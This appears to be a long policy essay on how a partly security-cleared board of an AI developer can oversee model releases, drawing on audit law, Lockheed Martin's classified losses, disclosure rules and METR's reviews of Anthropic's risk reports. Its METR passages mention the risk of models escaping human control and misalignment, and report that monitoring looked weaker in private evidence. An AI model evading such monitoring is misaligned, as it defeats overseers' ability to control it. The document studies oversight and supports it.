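Equal votes are worth keeping, even though they produce the wrong decision in the worked example. If the cleared directors object to half of the models that the test has passed, the other six directors can outvote them and prevent them from holding back hundreds of safe models. The board can give a credible objection more weight by requiring extra votes to override it for a limited time, which is easier to defend than giving some directors more votes than others.

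Uncleared directors can't know everything cleared directors know, but the gap can be narrowed. In the example, the six uncleared directors initially put the risk at 10%, while the cleared directors put it at 47%. A trustworthy objection raises the uncleared directors' estimate to 32%, which is still well below their colleagues' estimate but high enough for them to vote the same way. The uncleared directors of Crypto AG could not have narrowed the gap this way, because nobody who knew the secret would have objected in front of them.

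Directors remain most unequal in their power to ask questions. None of the procedures lets an uncleared director ask what the test measured or whether the cleared directors understood it. She can ask how often they have objected before, and she can press management as hard as anyone on the unclassified evidence. These questions are useful, but a cleared director who has misread a classified result could answer them honestly without revealing the mistake.

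Equal accountability is hard to justify if it means blaming all nine directors equally for a release that passed six to three. The six voted sensibly on what they knew, and the three tried to stop it. It is fairer to judge the six on what they could control, such as whether they agreed on a threshold, kept a record of objections and paid attention when three colleagues who seldom object did so.

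## Checking what most directors cannot see

Directors without clearance cannot check a colleague's interpretation of a classified test. Boards have a milder form of this problem with the company's accounts, which management prepares from thousands of entries. Most directors could not say how the company arrived at a particular figure. American law therefore gives one committee of directors sources of information that management does not control.

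### How an audit committee oversees accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after executives at Enron and WorldCom had misled investors with false accounts. Under Section 301, every audit committee member at a company listed on an American exchange must be an independent director. This mainly means that the director takes no money from the company except for board work and has no controlling tie to it.

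Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the audit committee hires the outside auditor, sets its fee and can dismiss it, and the auditor reports directly to the committee. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so the firm risked losing a lot of money if it displeased the executives who bought both. The Act also stops auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

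Section 301 requires the committee to have a procedure for complaints about the accounts, including anonymous ones from employees, and the money to hire its own lawyers and advisers. Section 407 requires a company to disclose whether the committee has at least one financial expert and, if not, why not. The company doesn't have to appoint one, but few boards want to publish their reasons for not having one.

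The New York Stock Exchange also requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, meaning staff or contractors who test the company's own controls. The audit committee must meet separately with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditor, because an auditor may be franker about the finance chief's estimates when the finance chief is not present.

The audit committee's members don't redo the accounts, and even the auditor checks only samples, such as by picking some sales from the ledger and looking for the contract, delivery record and payment for each. The members judge whether the auditor is competent, whether it got what it asked for and whether management's answers are consistent. They could do much of this for a classified test too.

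### When the accounts include secret contracts

A secret programme's costs and revenue still go into the company's public accounts. The hardest figure to check is often an estimate. Suppose a contractor agrees to build a secret aircraft for $1 billion. It has spent $400 million and expects to spend another $500 million, which would leave a profit of $100 million. Then a wing fails a test, and the engineers raise the remaining cost to $750 million. The total is now $1.15 billion, and the company must record the whole $150 million loss at once, before it has spent the money. An auditor who cannot learn about the wing cannot judge whether $750 million is enough.

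Large audit firms employ people with security clearances, but these staff still need access to the particular programme. They normally have to read the papers at a secure site and leave their notes there. If the partner who signs the audit opinion lacks access, she is in much the same position as an uncleared director, because she is responsible for a conclusion but cannot read the papers it is based on.

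The Defense Contract Audit Agency checks what contractors charge the Pentagon, and one of its units, the Field Detachment, covers secret programmes. The agency works for the buyer, so it looks for overcharging and has no duty to warn shareholders about a coming loss. A board should be just as careful about relying on the NSA's assessment of a model, because the NSA produces it for the government's purposes.

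If an agency or the company refuses to give an auditor access, the auditor first looks for another way to get the evidence. It may send someone who already has access to the programme, or check the payments the government has made. If it still lacks evidence about an amount large enough to matter to investors, it must qualify its opinion or decline to give one. The Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has done either. Management therefore has a strong reason to get an auditor access to the programme.

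Federal law contains one exemption for national security. Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act requires companies to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. Under section 13(b)(3), a company is not liable for breaching those duties if it acted on a specific written directive from the head of a federal agency responsible for national security, issued under presidential authority. The directive must set out the facts that justify it, and it expires after a year unless the agency head renews it. Each agency must also send the congressional intelligence committees a yearly summary of its directives.

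The exemption covers only the duties in section 13(b)(2), so on its face it does not permit a company to mislead investors, which other rules forbid. It also does not apply to safety tests, so an AI developer could not use it to excuse poor records of how a model behaved.

Agency directives that let a company lawfully keep inaccurate records create a problem for the audit committee, whose members could approve accounts without knowing that some of the records behind them are inaccurate. The public doesn't know how often agencies use these directives. A board that asks in advance for permission to tell an outside director about secret orders can include these directives in the request.

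### Lockheed Martin's losses on classified programmes

Lockheed Martin's recent accounts are a good test of this system because the company is checked by cleared directors, internal and outside auditors, and government inspectors. Bloomberg Law's *Lockheed CEO Accused of Insider Trading in Investor Lawsuit* and its earlier *Lockheed Investor Sues After Classified Program Profit Hit* (2025) give the losses. The figures for the share price falls come from *Lockheed Martin ($LMT) Classified Losses, Internal Controls Failure, and Misleading Guidance Case*, a page by 11thestate, a service that helps investors file claims.

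| Date | Losses on classified programmes | Fall in the share price |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | $80 million on one aeronautics programme | 6.1% |
| January 28, 2025 | $1.7 billion in the fourth quarter, $2.0 billion in the whole of 2024 | 9.2% |
| July 22, 2025 | $950 million on an aeronautics programme | 10.8% |

The losses came to almost $3 billion in less than two years. They did not cause all of the falls in the share price, because the company published its other results on the same days. In July it also recorded a $570 million charge on another programme.

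Investors learned how much the programme had lost, which division was responsible and a general cause. In October 2024 Lockheed Martin attributed the loss to higher-than-expected costs of meeting the programme's objectives. In July 2025 it cited performance problems. It did not say what the aircraft or weapon was, or what had gone wrong with it. Investors therefore had little basis for predicting whether the programme would lose more.

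In July 2025, a shareholder sued in the federal court in Manhattan on behalf of everyone who had bought the company's shares between January 23, 2024 and July 21, 2025. The shareholder accused the company of overstating its ability to review programme requirements and deliver on its contracts, according to Bloomberg Law. A second suit, brought on the company's behalf, accused the chief executive of insider trading and alleged that shareholders received misleading statements before they voted on re-electing directors in 2024 and 2025. Neither suit appears to have produced a published ruling, and it is unclear how far either has progressed.

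The public record also does not show what the directors knew. Under its charter, Lockheed Martin's classified committee reviews problems on secret programmes that could cause material losses, together with the steps taken to control them. It may do so with the internal and outside auditors. The committee could have discussed these programmes for a year before October 2024 or heard about the losses only shortly before investors did.

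The largest single-programme loss in the table came a few months after Lockheed Martin appointed a new finance chief, Evan Scott, in April 2025. He had begun what Bloomberg Law called a sweeping review. The timing doesn't prove that his review found the loss, but it is a reason to have estimates rechecked by someone who did not make them. An AI company could similarly ask a second cleared researcher to interpret the results of a classified test.

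### What carries over to AI safety

Most parts of audit practice have a workable equivalent for a board that oversees AI models, though each is weaker than the original.

| Audit practice | Version for model safety | Where it is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Independent members | No officers on the cleared committee | Members depend on the government for access |
| Financial expert | A member who can interpret a technical test, or a published reason for having none | The expert's clearance may arrive after the release |
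| Control of the outside auditor | The committee chooses the evaluator, sets the terms and approves any redactions | Few evaluators are qualified, and no regulator inspects their work |
| Private sessions | The committee meets cleared researchers, and the whole board meets the uncleared testers, without managers | Cleared researchers cannot discuss classified results with the whole board |
| Complaints channel | Employees can ask to see a cleared member of the committee | Details need a secure room |
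| Internal audit | A cleared auditor from outside the testing team checks that promised steps happened | The auditor can confirm the steps but not that the model is safe |

An outside firm often runs a company's complaints hotline, and a researcher who left a classified message there would be committing a security breach. At Halden AI, the message should contain only a request for a meeting. If the complaint is about the committee, the researcher can take it to the inspector general, who investigates misconduct at the agency concerned.

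A board also needs a rule for when to report problems to directors outside the committee. Lockheed Martin's annual report from January 2024, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *LOCKHEED MARTIN CORP 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2024), describes one for cyber incidents. The company tells the full board about any incident with a moderate or higher effect on the business, even if the effect is too small to matter to the accounts. The classified committee handles the cybersecurity of secret programmes. Halden could adopt a similar rule for model failures, since staff can judge a failure's effect on customers without revealing how the government found it.

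The analogy with auditing fails because the two kinds of evaluator measure different things. Auditors measure money under detailed rules, so two competent firms with the same ledger should reach nearly the same profit figure. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works on outside investigations of AI companies, argues that nothing comparable exists for the risk of losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence.

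Even a numerical estimate can leave much of this uncertainty. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California that tests frontier AI models, estimated in November 2026 how much faster Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, a range that would be too wide for an audit of a company's profit.

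Mistakes in accounts also tend to surface. A contractor that underestimates the cost of an aircraft eventually has to pay the bills, as Lockheed Martin did. But if a company underestimates a model's danger, it may see no sign of the mistake until an attack years later. If nothing goes wrong after a release, the directors still don't know whether the committee judged well or was lucky.

An evaluator also has less bargaining power than an auditor. A listed company needs an auditor's opinion to file its accounts, but no law requires a developer to get an evaluator's opinion before releasing a model. Halden's board can give the evaluator some of this power by requiring a statement before each release on whether the evaluator received the evidence it asked for, and by taking a separate recorded vote if it did not.

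### What METR learned from Anthropic's private evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much a reviewer's opinion can depend on what it sees. In May 2026, METR published its review of the section on AI automating research in Anthropic's February report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR found that the summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to support much of a conclusion.

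METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. A board that looked only at the verdict would have learned that an outside reviewer agreed with management, but not that management's argument was weak.

Anthropic's next report, its *Risk Report* (2026), covered its models as of July. Claude, the company's own model, reviewed the report's misalignment assessment, but no audit committee would count that review as independent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

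Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but the private examples had changed one of their reasons. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The kind of reason behind an approval matters to a partly cleared board because the reason may stop applying while the approval still stands. If a committee approves H4 because the model is too weak to do much harm, the approval is little evidence that H5 is safe. But if it approves H4 because a filter works, the directors can test the filter again on H5. The cleared committee should therefore ask the agency for permission to tell the other directors which kind of reason it relied on, even if it cannot share the evidence.

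A wider review in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), produced a similar result. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Both statements could be true, but a director who had read only the public one would have been less worried.

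None of this withheld material appears to have been classified. Anthropic said its later redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster, so its directors could ordinarily read what METR read. Directors at any developer should ask for the private version of a risk report.

### How independent the evaluators are

METR wrote its October review under a contract that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, although Anthropic made no redactions. Anthropic has since offered better terms, described in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which give METR's staff access like an employee's and don't let the company veto their reports. Evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team works in Anthropic's offices on company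 equipment.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR's greater access did not give the public more evidence. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to say which conclusions depended on the missing material, but readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. An uncleared director has to rely on the cleared committee in the same way, and she should at least get the same notice of what is missing.

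Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement is no real check. In Gyges's view, METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. These are fair objections to treating METR as an auditor. But METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment apart from free use of its models, whereas an accounting firm depends on its clients' fees. METR was also willing to publish criticism that Anthropic could have vetoed.

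OpenAI's arrangement has tighter limits. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on OpenAI's own alignment tests. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot but agreed that it did not meet the promise.

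Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. A board should insist on the same right for any evaluator it hires, and the evaluator should report to directors first. The committee, rather than management, should settle disputes over redactions, because managers who want to release a model have an interest in what the evaluator leaves out.

A company cannot give an evaluator access to the NSA's assessment, so embedded evaluators help uncleared directors most by checking the company's own tests, safeguards and monitoring.

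### Federal research centres as outside assessors

Someone else would have to check the classified tests. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a Federation of American Scientists policy proposal from October 2026, Mingyan Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both helps to set the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the process to catch errors. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint as assessors federally funded research and development centres, which are nonprofit organisations that do long-term technical work for a government sponsor.

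Liu names four candidates: a MITRE centre for national security engineering, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, so the extra cost should be manageable. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before the government uses them.

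The proposal deals better with the developers' influence than with the government's. All four centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre, which would be checking its own sponsor's benchmark. Carnegie Mellon has a different conflict, because Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, works there. MITRE or Lincoln Laboratory would be a safer first choice, though neither is fully independent of the Defense Department.

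Having a centre review every result would also take up part of the government's 30 days with a model. A yearly review of the benchmark would be better. The centre could check whether the tasks resemble real attacks, whether repeated runs give similar scores and how often the test flags harmless models.

A full review would presumably be classified, so uncleared directors could not see the evidence. But the centre could publish a short unclassified opinion on whether the benchmark is sound and, if the agencies agree, a range for its error rate. Even a rough range would help uncleared directors decide how much weight to give a cleared colleague's objection. No agency appears to have adopted the proposal, but Halden can ask the NSA now whether anyone outside the agency has reviewed its benchmark.

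### Tests an uncleared director can run

A director needs no clearance for any of these tests, although the general counsel should first check that the answers are unclassified.

1. Ask who has read the assessment and whom they report to. If everyone on the list works for the chief executive, the committee has no independent source.
2. Put the dates in order: when the company submitted the model, when the results arrived, when the committee met and when management set the release date. A committee that met for half an hour on the day before release probably did not test much.
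3. Choose one safeguard that management promised after an earlier review, and have an engineer show that it is running. An auditor follows a sale from the ledger to the payment in the same way.
4. Pick one of the company's own tests at random and have a different team rerun it. If the scores differ a lot, ask for the reason before voting.
5. Compare the public and private versions of the risk report, and ask counsel for the legal basis of each redaction. If the reason is a trade secret, ask to read the passage.
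6. Meet the outside evaluator without management and ask what it requested and did not receive.
7. Ask how many safety complaints employees made in the past year, and how long the oldest has been open. If there were none at a company with hundreds of researchers, find out whether the staff know about the channel.
8. Ask two cleared directors separately, in writing, a question that the agency has agreed they may answer, such as whether the approved summary is fair. If their answers differ, ask them to reread the assessment together.
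9. Have an outside expert plant a serious error in an unclassified test report, and ask the cleared committee to review it. Tell the members beforehand that such an exercise will happen at some point in the year. If they miss the error in a report that everyone can read, the board should get them a technical adviser before it relies on their reading of a secret one.

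## Keeping records and answering to investors, regulators and courts

If H4 causes harm two years after its release, shareholders and regulators will want to know why Halden AI's board approved it, and they will start with the minutes. Some of the board's reasons are classified, so Halden needs one record that outsiders can read and another that only people with security clearances can read.

### Minutes in two parts

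The open minutes should state the question, who had access to classified information, what summary the other directors received and how everyone voted. A classified annex holds the rest. This specimen, with invented names, covers the vote at the end of the committee's 30-day delay:

> The board of Halden AI met on 14 May from 10:00 to 12:20, with all nine directors present, to decide whether to release H4 with the filter that Halden built during the delay. Of the directors, only the chair and General Ward have read the government's assessment of H4. Every director received the NSA-approved summary, Halden's own cyber tests and management's recommendation. The committee stated, in words the NSA approved on 12 May, "We have reviewed the assessment. We consider the summary fair and do not object to release with the new filter." Dr Tremblay asked why the filter missed 4 of 60 long attacks. The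 head of testing said that it checks each hour of activity separately and that a fix would take six weeks. The board asked for weekly reports until then. It voted eight to one for release, with Dr Tremblay opposed because of the missed attacks. The facility security officer holds a classified annex with the committee's reasons.

The facility security officer should show the draft to the NSA before it circulates, because the existence of the assessment or the annex might be secret. The annex should list what the two directors read and when, how they understood it, where they disagreed, and what they asked the agency's permission to tell the board. They should write it within a day or two, because they cannot keep private notes.

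Whoever writes the classified annex needs a security clearance, which may rule out the board's usual secretary. According to the Congressional Research Service, holders must keep classified information in approved equipment or facilities and off unsecured networks. A Top Secret annex could leave the building only in two layers of wrapping, with an authorised courier.

Halden may also have to give up the annex while shareholders can still sue. Under the contractor rulebook, a company can normally keep classified material for only two years after a contract ends, unless the customer agrees to longer. Delaware shareholders usually have about three years to sue over a breach of duty. Halden should therefore ask the agency in advance either to let it keep the annex longer or to store a copy for it.

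The private risk estimates that directors give the secretary before a vote are records too. The board should decide beforehand whether to keep them, because a court can punish a company for destroying evidence after a lawsuit becomes likely.

### What shareholders can inspect since 2025

Section 220 of Delaware's company law lets a shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, inspect a company's books and records. Shareholders often do this before deciding whether to sue. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) describes how courts had gradually extended the right from formal documents to emails and text messages.

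Delaware again narrowed stockholders' right to inspect corporate books and records on March 25, 2025. According to Perkins Coie, the amended law's list of books and records includes the minutes of board and committee meetings, records of board and committee actions, and the materials those bodies received in connection with those actions. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) notes that the list omits informal email.

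Minutes now matter more because a shareholder can seldom use emails at this stage to fill gaps in them. In the Blue Bell case, the shareholder's claim survived partly because the minutes did not mention listeria. If Halden's open minutes for May recorded only that "the board discussed H4", a shareholder could argue that nobody had asked about its dangers, and the proof that somebody had asked would be locked in a safe. Good minutes can also end a weak lawsuit. According to Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025), a company can require a shareholder to treat the documents it hands over as part of any later complaint, so the judge can read the whole passage, not just the sentence the shareholder quotes.

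A court can still order a company to hand over records beyond the statutory list if the company has no minutes or certain other formal records, or if the shareholder has a "compelling need" for them. Cooley warns that the "compelling need" exception could be applied so broadly that the list no longer limits much. If a lawsuit gets past its early stages, the shareholder can demand emails through ordinary discovery.

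The classified annex appears to fit the statutory definition because it records a committee's action. Goodwin notes that a company may redact irrelevant information, but the annex is highly relevant. Halden would therefore have to refuse to produce it on the ground that federal law forbids disclosure, and no published decision seems to cover such a refusal. A board that kept only a classified record would be in a weaker position, because a judge might treat the meeting as having no minutes and order the company to produce emails instead.

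The summary that the NSA approved for nine directors is also a board paper, so a shareholder may obtain it and quote it in a complaint. Halden can impose reasonable confidentiality terms, but it should still warn the agency of this risk when it asks for the summary. The agency might then approve less text, but that is better than discovering the problem during a lawsuit.

### What a listed company leaves out of its filings

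A public company must tell investors about important risks, but Rule 0-6 under the Securities Exchange Act bars it from including classified information in anything it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*. The company must first submit the material to the responsible agency, then file the agency's written statement that the information is classified or that the agency has yet to decide. The rule dates from 1968, and eCFR's *Rules of General Application* still listed it in August 2026.

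eCFR's *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* sets out a matching rule for share-offering prospectuses, Rule 171. It is relevant to Anthropic, which filed its prospectus in October. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue every director over a material misstatement or omission in a registration statement. An outside director's main defence is that she investigated reasonably and believed the statement was true, so an uncleared director should ask whether a cleared person has compared the passages on model safety with any classified findings.

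Neither rule permits a company to mislead. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not breach the SEC's main anti-fraud rule on misleading statements, but that a half-truth can. If Halden writes that "H4 poses no unusual cyber risk" while two of its directors know of a classified finding that it does, the sentence would probably be misleading, even though Halden could lawfully omit the finding. It is safer to write "in our own tests, H4 performed no better than models already on sale", if that is true and the rest of the filing doesn't suggest that these are the only tests. The separate national security exemption for accounting records would not help, because it covers only a company's books and controls.

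Cyber incidents have their own delay. A listed company must normally report a material incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. The Department of Justice (2023) explains how the Attorney General can postpone this:

- up to 30 days, if disclosure poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety;
- up to 30 more days, if that risk continues;
- up to 60 more in extraordinary circumstances, for national security only.

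That makes 120 days. Any longer delay needs an order from the SEC.

The department considers whether disclosing an incident would be dangerous, not whether the incident itself was, and it expects most companies to be able to describe an incident in general terms. A company applies through the FBI and should contact it well before deciding whether the incident is material. If Halden learned only from the FBI that model weights had been stolen, an agency could begin the process itself, with Halden's agreement. The department considers disclosure riskier when a company learned of an incident only from the government.

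A delay in telling the public does not justify delaying telling the board. The Attorney General's decision does not by itself classify anything, so uncleared directors can be told about the incident unless some other rule prevents it. The reporting duty may also change. In April 2026, ICBA, a trade group for community banks, joined others in asking the SEC to rescind it (ICBA, 2026), so counsel should check the current rule before relying on these deadlines.

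### State laws and the European code

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's text.

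New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the act in 2026, replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's law, including its rule on redactions. Both laws let a developer redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

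The five-year rule could conflict with the contractor rules, under which Halden might have to return classified material after two years. Halden can avoid this by having uncleared staff write its public reports from unclassified tests, so there is nothing classified to redact or keep. Both laws require summaries of assessments that the developer conducted under its own framework. On an ordinary reading, this does not include the NSA's assessments.

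Both states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An uncleared employee could, in good faith, write a reassuring sentence that a cleared director knows is wrong. The statutes do not specify whose knowledge counts, so a cleared person should read the report before publication. If that person objects to a sentence but cannot explain why, Halden can cut it.

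The redaction clauses cover documents that a developer publishes, but New York's section on incident reports to the state has no such clause. If Halden learned about an incident from a classified briefing, federal secrecy law would still take priority, but Halden would have 72 hours to get the agency's approval for an unclassified report. New York's regulator can designate an equivalent federal reporting rule for developers to follow instead, but developers must then send the state copies of their federal reports. Those copies would raise the same problem if they contained anything classified.

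Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have a board committee or another suitable independent body oversee their risk management. They also agree to name executives who are responsible for the risks and to have internal or outside auditors check the work. They must give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

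| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| Role of the board | None specified; the framework must cover internal governance | None specified; the framework must cover internal governance | A committee or other independent body oversees risk management |
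| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the code; the AI Act has its own fines |

A European regulator could fairly ask how uncleared directors have the access to information promised under the code. Halden's best answer would be to give the code's oversight role to the full board, or to a safety committee that uses all the unclassified evidence, with the cleared committee as an addition. Halden could not send the regulator the NSA's assessment as evidence.

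Federal policy could override the state laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), both laws may conflict with the administration's efforts to limit state regulation of AI. Developers should plan to comply until a court or Congress overrides them.

### Secret evidence in civil and criminal cases

Suppose a shareholder sues Halden's directors over H4, and the directors want to use the annex to show that the committee had good reasons. The government can claim the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a civil case if disclosing it would endanger national security. The head of the responsible department must make the claim, after personally considering the matter. The privilege belongs to the government, so the directors cannot claim it to protect themselves or waive it to clear their names.

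The Supreme Court set out the modern rule on state secrets in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber had crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians who died asked for the accident report. The Court let the Air Force withhold it without first showing it to a judge. When the government declassified the report decades later, it described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment. A federal appeals court still refused to reopen the case in 2005. Directors therefore cannot count on a judge to examine a secrecy claim closely.

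When a court excludes evidence under the state secrets privilege, the case usually continues without it. But the judge may dismiss the case if the shareholder can no longer prove the claim, if a trial would inevitably reveal secrets, or if the directors lose evidence that would have given them a valid defence. The last ground protects directors from an unfair judgment, but it may leave a shareholder with no remedy against a board that behaved badly.

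Directors cannot count on secrecy to get a shareholder's lawsuit dismissed. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two contractors said the Navy had withheld knowledge about stealth technology that they needed to build the A-12 aircraft. Secrecy made it impossible to try that defence, so the Supreme Court left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit, and neither could recover money from the other. The Court limited its ruling to government contracts, and a shareholder's case might have no such neutral outcome. If the claim rests on Halden's own poor test results, a judge could let it go ahead while the annex stays secret. The open minutes might then be the directors' best evidence.

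Criminal cases work differently because the government brings them. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980, partly to stop defendants from escaping trial by threatening to reveal secrets. A defendant must tell the court before trial which classified information he expects to use. The judge then decides, in a closed hearing if the Attorney General requests one, whether it is relevant and admissible. The government may offer a summary or an admission of facts instead, and the judge accepts it if it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to defend himself.

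If the judge finds the substitute for the classified evidence inadequate and the Attorney General still refuses to release the information, the judge can dismiss the charges or impose a lesser penalty on the prosecution. A director on trial therefore has a stronger claim to use relevant classified evidence than one being sued by a shareholder. In either case, her lawyer needs a clearance and access to the information before she can discuss it with them, so she should ask for a cleared lawyer at the first sign of legal action.

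### Joseph Nacchio and Qwest's secret contracts

In December 2005 federal prosecutors charged Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of the Denver telephone company Qwest, with 42 counts of insider trading over about $100 million of share sales in early 2001. They said he had sold because he knew Qwest was likely to miss its public revenue targets, which depended heavily on one-off sales of network capacity. Nacchio tried to use classified evidence to explain why he had been optimistic.

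Nacchio's lawyers wanted to show that he had expected valuable secret contracts from government agencies. He might then have believed in the targets even when colleagues who didn't know about the contracts warned him. Nacchio also alleged that the NSA had withheld work after he refused, in February 2001, to take part in a programme he thought was illegal. The courts never established whether this allegation was true.

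The trial judge, Edward Nottingham, excluded the classified evidence under the 1980 Act. In April 2007 the jury convicted Nacchio on 19 counts and acquitted him on 23, and Nottingham sentenced him to six years in prison. In 2008 an appeals panel upheld the ruling on classified evidence, reasoning that an insider who weighs secret good news against secret bad news and then trades is using two pieces of inside information, which is no better than using one. The panel ordered a new trial only because it found that the judge had wrongly excluded a defence economist. The full appeals court restored the convictions in 2009 by five votes to four. A new judge reduced the sentence to 70 months in 2010 and ordered Nacchio to forfeit about $44.6 million.

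The panel's reasoning would not apply directly to a decision to release a model. Nacchio's contracts did not excuse him because the law required him either to disclose what he knew or not to trade. A director voting on a release has no such choice, and what she read is direct evidence of whether she decided carefully. But she would still have to persuade a judge that the secret evidence was relevant. In Nacchio's case, his public statements to investors counted for more than the contracts he hoped for but could not describe.

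The case is a clearer warning about share sales. A cleared director may know something that would move the company's share price but that she can't disclose for years. The lawyer who approves directors' trades may not be cleared to know that she has this information. She can arrange sales in advance under a written trading plan, adopted before any briefing and while she knows nothing important that investors don't. Without such a plan, she should not trade while the information is secret and could still move the share price.

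### Reporting a hidden danger

Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying information in order to hide wrongdoing, inefficiency or administrative error. Because the ban depends on the official's purpose, a document that reveals a crime may still be properly classified, for example because it would also expose a spy. Prosecutors could charge a director who took her suspicions to a newspaper, even if she turned out to be right.

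A board member who thinks information was wrongly classified can go to the Information Security Oversight Office as well as the agency that marked it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the office's director can order an agency to declassify information that was classified in violation of the executive order on classification. The office decides whether information should be secret, so it is the wrong place for a complaint that a model is unsafe.

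If General Ward comes to believe that the NSA is playing down H4's dangers because it wants to use the model itself, he can report this to the NSA's inspector general or the intelligence community's inspector general. His first message should ask only for a secure way to report. Under a 1998 law, employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors can report an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether the complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to forward it.

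If a director thinks Halden's chief executive is hiding a classified finding, he should normally start with the cleared committee and its cleared lawyer. If they do nothing, he can report to the agency that owns the information. He can also tell the whole board, the SEC or a state regulator about anything unclassified, such as a false date in the minutes or a safeguard that management never installed.

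Directors have weaker protections against retaliation than staff. Federal law protects contractors' employees who report a serious danger to public safety connected with a government contract, although the rules for intelligence work differ. SB 53 protects "covered employees" who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An outside director is usually not an employee, so General Ward may have no protection under either law. SB 53 also cannot authorise an employee to give classified information to a state official who lacks access to it.

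SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report catastrophic dangers anonymously inside the company, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors accused in a report do not receive it. The seven directors who have not read the assessment can therefore learn what worries the engineers, as long as the engineers leave out anything classified.
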